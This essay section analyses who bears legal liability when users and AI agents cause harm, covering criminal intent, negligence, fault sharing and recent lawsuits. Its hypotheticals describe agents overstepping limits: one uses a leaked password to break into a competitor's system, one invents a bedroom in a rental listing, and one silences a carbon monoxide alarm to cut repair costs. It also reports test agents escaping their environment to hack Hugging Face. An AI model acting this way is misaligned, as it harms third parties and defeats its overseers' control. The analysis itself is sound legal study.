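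The objection is weaker when the agent could reach the goal honestly. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to let his flat quickly, and the agent invents a second bedroom. If he had no reason to expect this, he is at most careless for not reading the listing. If he reads it and leaves the false claim in place, or gives the same instruction after a tenant complains, he has accepted the lie. The rental fraudster from earlier sections can't say he had no reason to expect a lie, because he has no flat to let.

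A responsibility gap is most plausible when the agent does something that neither its user nor its developer could reasonably have foreseen. The moral crumple zone applies better to employees who have to use an agent to pursue someone else's goal. Neither concept describes a user who expects the agent to cheat and keeps the profit.

It can be hard to tell these users apart. Rahwan points out that a log might contain the instruction "maximize my profit" without showing whether the user meant honest profit. Köbis would require records of what people delegate and, in sensitive areas such as finance, limit instructions that contain only a goal. Such records would be more useful if they also showed what the user saw afterwards and whether the user repeated the instruction. Courts have their own rules on fault, but they too would need evidence of what the user knew.

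## Who answers in law when a user and a model cause harm

A court can't punish a model or make it pay, so legal responsibility has to fall on the people and companies involved. That raises three separate questions: whether the user committed a crime, whether the user or the provider owes the victim compensation, and whether the provider broke a duty to a regulator. A user who is innocent of any crime may still owe damages, and a provider may pay a large fine while the victim gets nothing.

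### What the user meant to happen

Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, called the mental element. Many American states follow a model code with four levels of this element: purpose (wanting the result), knowledge (being practically certain of it), recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice). Fraud requires an intent to deceive. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization.

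The rental fraudster from earlier sections is an easy case. He means to keep the deposits, so he is guilty whether he or a chatbot worded the advertisement. Criminal law has long treated someone who commits a crime through an unwitting helper, such as a deceived courier, as the person who committed it. (A worker whom a gang forces to run scams may have a defence of duress.)

Legal responsibility is hard to assign when the user sets a broad goal and the model chooses an unlawful way to reach it. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out what a competitor will charge next month, and the agent uses a leaked password to log in to the competitor's system. The owner wanted the prices but did not ask for a break-in or know about it. A prosecutor would have to prove that the owner intended the unauthorized access, and the instruction alone doesn't show that. There may be nobody who is criminally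 responsible for the break-in.

A few extra facts could change the result. If the agent described its plan and the owner approved it, the owner intended the access. If the owner learned about the password afterwards and gave the agent the same task a month later, the second break-in would be much easier to prosecute than the first.

An owner who suspected a break-in and switched off the agent's reports to avoid finding out would also be at risk. American courts can treat such "willful blindness" as knowledge. The Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately avoid learning it. An owner who never wondered how the agent got the prices meets neither requirement. A vague instruction can therefore protect a careless user from conviction, but gives much less protection to someone who took steps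 to stay ignorant.

Legislators could make recklessness enough for a conviction. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but the offender must know that the act is unauthorised, so it probably wouldn't cover the shop owner. A broader offence would catch more people who let agents run without checking them. It would also criminalise people who misjudged software they barely understood, and compensation is usually a better response to that kind of carelessness.

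Convicting a provider is harder when the user chose the crime, because an accomplice normally has to intend to help. The Florida Attorney General has announced a criminal investigation connected with the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Prosecutors opened it after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Offering a chatbot to the public is weak evidence that a company meant to help a particular murderer. Proof that its employees knew about a specific plan and chose to keep helping would be much stronger evidence.

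### Negligence and defective products

Civil claims require less proof of blame. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the damage. In an analysis of an AI bill, the California Legislature (2025) summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves.

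In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the required level of care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a provider could train its agent not to use passwords it finds, at a cost of $2 million a year, and this would prevent 50 break-ins with an average loss of $100,000. The precaution would save $5 million, so leaving it out looks negligent. But if it also stopped authorised security testers from doing work worth $4 million, its total cost would be $6 million and the provider would have a reasonable argument against it. Courts rarely have such neat figures, but they often weigh the same things.

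A provider can also argue that somebody else's deliberate crime was the real cause of the harm. This defence is weaker if the provider should have foreseen the crime, particularly if its staff had already noticed what the user was doing.

Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The defect may be in how the manufacturer made a particular item, in the design, or in the warnings. In a case about a model, the victim would usually argue that a safer design was practical or that the provider should have warned users about a known behaviour. Courts are still deciding when AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed.

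Product liability and negligence claims are better suited to injuries and damaged property than to lost money. American courts generally don't allow product liability claims in tort for purely financial losses, and they restrict negligence claims for such losses. A student who loses a deposit to the rental fraudster therefore has a strong fraud claim against him but a weak claim against the company whose model wrote the advertisement.

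### Dividing the damages

When several people are at fault, a jury can assign each a percentage of the fault. Suppose a property manager has an AI agent run a building's heating system and tells it to reduce spending on repair visits. A carbon monoxide alarm keeps triggering these visits, so the agent silences it, and a tenant is poisoned. The damages are $200,000, of which $120,000 is for medical bills and lost wages and $80,000 is for pain and suffering.

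The manager had ignored two messages from the agent that mentioned the alarm. The provider had seen the model silence alarms in tests but released it without a fix or a warning. The tenant had taken the battery out of a detector in the flat. A jury might divide the loss like this:

| | Share of fault | Bills and wages | Pain and suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager (the user) | 50% | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
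| Provider | 40% | $48,000 | $32,000 | $80,000 |
| Tenant (not compensated) | 10% | $12,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |

If the manager has no money, how much the tenant can collect depends on the state. In California, the tenant can collect from the provider all $108,000 for bills and wages, but only the provider's own $32,000 share for pain and suffering. The provider pays $140,000, and the tenant goes without the manager's $40,000 share for pain and suffering. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider pays $80,000 and the tenant goes without $100,000.

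Now suppose the manager wanted to hurt the tenant and told the agent a false story to get the alarm silenced. If the jury put 90% of the fault on the manager and 10% on the provider, and the manager couldn't pay, the provider would owe $128,000 in California: all $120,000 for bills and wages, plus $8,000 for pain and suffering. Because a small share of the fault can leave a provider owing most of the damages, it would probably try to avoid any liability by arguing that the manager's crime, not the model's design, caused the injury.

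### California's bar on blaming the machine

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. In the heating example, neither the manager nor the provider could escape liability to the tenant by saying that the agent had acted alone.

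The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to others. The bill also doesn't give victims a new claim, so the tenant still has to prove negligence or a defect.

California removed the defence that "the agent did it by itself", but a provider can still argue something that sounds similar, that "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do it". This argument depends on what the provider knew or should have known, so the victim can answer it with evidence such as test results or earlier complaints. In the heating example, the provider's own tests would defeat it.

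Liability for foreseeable harm could discourage companies from testing, because a test that reveals dangerous behaviour makes later harm foreseeable. But releasing an agent without reasonable tests may itself be negligent, so a company that chose not to test would also be taking a serious legal risk.

### Terms of use and people who never accepted them

Providers may also cite their terms of use in their defense. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their teenage son, Adam. The Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reports their allegation that ChatGPT had given him explicit instructions. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and relied partly on its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm or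 bypassing its safeguards.

A user's breach of the provider's terms can support an argument that the user shares the fault, but it is weaker evidence that the provider has none. A provider that bans a particular use has evidently foreseen it, and a victim can ask what the provider did to enforce the ban, especially if its own systems had detected the danger. The terms are also harder to enforce against teenagers, because minors can cancel many contracts.

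The provider's terms protect it even less against someone who never agreed to them. The poisoned tenant has no contract with the provider, so a clause limiting what users can claim doesn't limit the tenant's claim. The provider may later be able to recover from the manager some of what it paid the tenant, if the terms allow it and the manager can pay.

### Whether an agent has its user's permissions

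A website's owner may dispute that an AI agent logged in to a user's account has the same permissions as the user. Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, in November 2025 over Comet's Assistant, an agent that can shop on Amazon for a user. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent.

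Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed Facebook to shut out Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that it probably needed Amazon's permission, whatever its users had agreed to.

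The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August and sent the case back to the lower court. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. They reached the same view of Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law.

The decision depended heavily on how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around the site. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in a customer's address, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser doesn't receive instructions from its maker's servers on what to click, so the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's. The court noted "little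 to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an AI agent.

The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity's position in court, praised the decision on the grounds that users operate the tool. That fairly describes someone who asks for a product and watches the Assistant find it, but it is less convincing for an agent that works overnight on the provider's machines and connects to the website from there. Such an agent looks more like the service in *Power Ventures*, and a court might treat it differently.

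The ruling also doesn't establish that an agent always has its user's permissions. It was an early decision on who "accesses" a site. It left open what happens if a website validly withdraws a user's own permission, and it didn't address an agent that goes somewhere its user never mentioned. A court that applied the same reasoning to the shop owner's agent might find that the provider didn't access the competitor's system and that the owner didn't intend to. The competitor could then have trouble using the anti-hacking law against either of them, but it might still have a negligence claim.

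### When the user wanted the harm and when nobody did

Florida's civil case against OpenAI concerns harm that users often intended. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint, filed on 1 June, with ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state's announcement also refers to a university shooting. On that part of the case, OpenAI can argue that the gunman decided to kill. Florida would have to show that OpenAI's own failures contributed to the harm despite that decision.

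California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is different because no customer wanted the attack. It concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. According to the broadcaster KQED, the models had been told to hack, but not to leave the test environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately removed some safeguards, and missed earlier signs that agents had escaped.

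Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in tests more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If some of those escapes came before the July attack, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not have expected another. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem found at every major AI lab. That reply may suggest that the problem is difficult to solve, but a problem shared by the whole industry is also easier to foresee.

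OpenAI developed and used the agents, so there is no separate user to share the blame. Even under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a court could treat OpenAI as the user who accessed Hugging Face. The case is therefore a poor guide to cases in which a customer's agent oversteps, where a judge would have to compare the customer's instructions and supervision with the provider's design and warnings.

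California's suit relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state seeks court orders that change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits, the return of improperly obtained money, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but not compensation for Hugging Face's losses. A separate suit by nonprofits against five AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also lists attacks by models acting without human control, including one on an Australian health database. It seeks court orders, not damages. Such suits may prevent future harm, but an organisation that wants compensation for a break-in will usually have to bring its own claim.

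### Duties to regulators

A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't have to prove that a breach caused a particular loss. The EU's AI Act divides legal duties among companies that supply general-purpose models, companies that supply finished AI systems built on them, and "deployers", who use a system under their own authority. The term excludes someone who uses a chatbot for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that uses an agent to assess borrowers is a deployer, and it can take on a system provider's duties if it substantially changes a high-risk system.

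*Regulating AI Agents* argues that this division works badly for agents. Each company has only part of the information, and duties to pass it on don't fully solve the problem of "many hands", in which no single organisation is clearly responsible for the result. Most of the Act's obligations apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which many agents are not, and legislators have postponed those obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse. The accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models covers it in much more detail, but signing the code is voluntary.

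The AI Act is mainly a safety law and was not meant to decide who compensates a victim. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to prove that a company's fault caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as recent incidents with agents prompt new calls for liability rules.

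The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers injury, damage to personal property and some lost data, so it would help the poisoned tenant. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the student's lost deposit.

California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. This may help explain why the attorney general turned to older, more general laws.

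Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators called this a "duty of care", a term from negligence law, but a duty enforced by an official doesn't necessarily let a victim sue. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

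The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The outline described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules. The three sponsors have since published a discussion draft. In early December the Act was one of three major federal proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law.

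A rule that makes providers liable for a model's unintended actions must specify whose intentions count. When a fraudster uses a model to write a false rental advertisement, he intends the result but the provider does not. If the user's intentions count, the provider isn't liable under the rule for that fraud, but it is liable when a landlord's AI agent adds a nonexistent bedroom to a listing without being told to. If only the provider's intentions count, it could be liable for almost every misuse of the model, including its customers' crimes.

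### Arguments for placing liability on providers or users

The main argument for provider liability is that providers can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. One change to a model can protect everyone its agents might affect, while a potential victim can't negotiate with every person who might run an agent. A provider also has test results and records from many customers. If it has to pay for the harm its models cause, it has a reason to use that information, and it can spread the cost through prices or insurance.

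Provider liability also helps victims when they can't identify the user or the user has no money. But a provider is responsible only if it should have done something differently, not just because it is easy to find and able to pay. A telephone company is easier to find than an anonymous caller, yet few people would make it pay for every fraud committed by telephone.

One argument for holding users liable is that they control the purpose for which the model is used. Only the rental fraudster knows that he has no flat. If providers had to pay for all such frauds, they might refuse to write rental advertisements, demand documents from every landlord or stop serving small customers. This would hurt honest users, and the fraudster could still write the advertisement himself. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court similarly declined to hold social media companies liable for aiding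 a terrorist attack merely because terrorists had used their widely available services.

This argument is much weaker when the model chose the harmful method. The shop owner chose a lawful purpose and may not know that agents sometimes use leaked passwords. The provider is more likely to know and can change the model. Making the owner pay for all the harm would encourage closer supervision, but people buy agents partly to avoid supervising each step, and many wouldn't recognise the danger if they saw it.

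The law should probably hold users primarily responsible for harm they intended, and providers primarily responsible for dangerous methods that users neither requested nor had reason to expect. Each should still be liable for its own carelessness. For example, a provider should share liability for a user's fraud if it ignored clear warnings about that user, and a property manager should share liability for a method the agent chose if the manager ignored messages about an alarm. Courts would have to examine records of instructions, warnings and approvals, which is slower than always making the same party pay, but providers would not have to pay for lies they had no reasonable way to detect.

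### Victims with nobody to sue

Even good rules on shared fault can leave a victim with no one to recover money from. The student may have a valid claim against the rental fraudster but be unable to enforce it, because he may have used a stolen identity or live in a country where a foreign court order has little effect. If the provider took reasonable care, the student has no negligence claim against it. The rental site may be protected too, because Section 230, a US law, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post.

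Open-weight models create a similar problem for people who suffer physical harm. Someone may alter a downloaded model and run it anonymously. The original developer is easy to identify but may reasonably argue that the alteration caused the harm. Holding the developer liable for every later version would discourage open releases, but protecting it completely would leave some victims with no claim against anyone they can find.

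A victim can also lose in court when everyone was reasonably careful. If the heating agent had silenced the alarm in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, and the manager had supervised it properly, the tenant's negligence claims could fail. California's ban on blaming the AI would not change that. The tenant might still have a product liability claim, but someone who had lost only money usually would not.

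Other victims never find out that a model was involved, or can't prove what it did. The user may have deleted the conversation, and a provider with zero data retention may have no copy. Rules requiring companies to keep and disclose evidence would help, but they would somewhat reduce privacy.

Victims can sometimes be compensated without anyone finding the person at fault. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many people who were tricked into making a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost. A student who had paid the rental fraudster this way could get the money back without identifying him or proving that a chatbot wrote the advertisement. The scheme doesn't cover cryptocurrency, transfers abroad, or a company's losses when an agent breaks into its systems.
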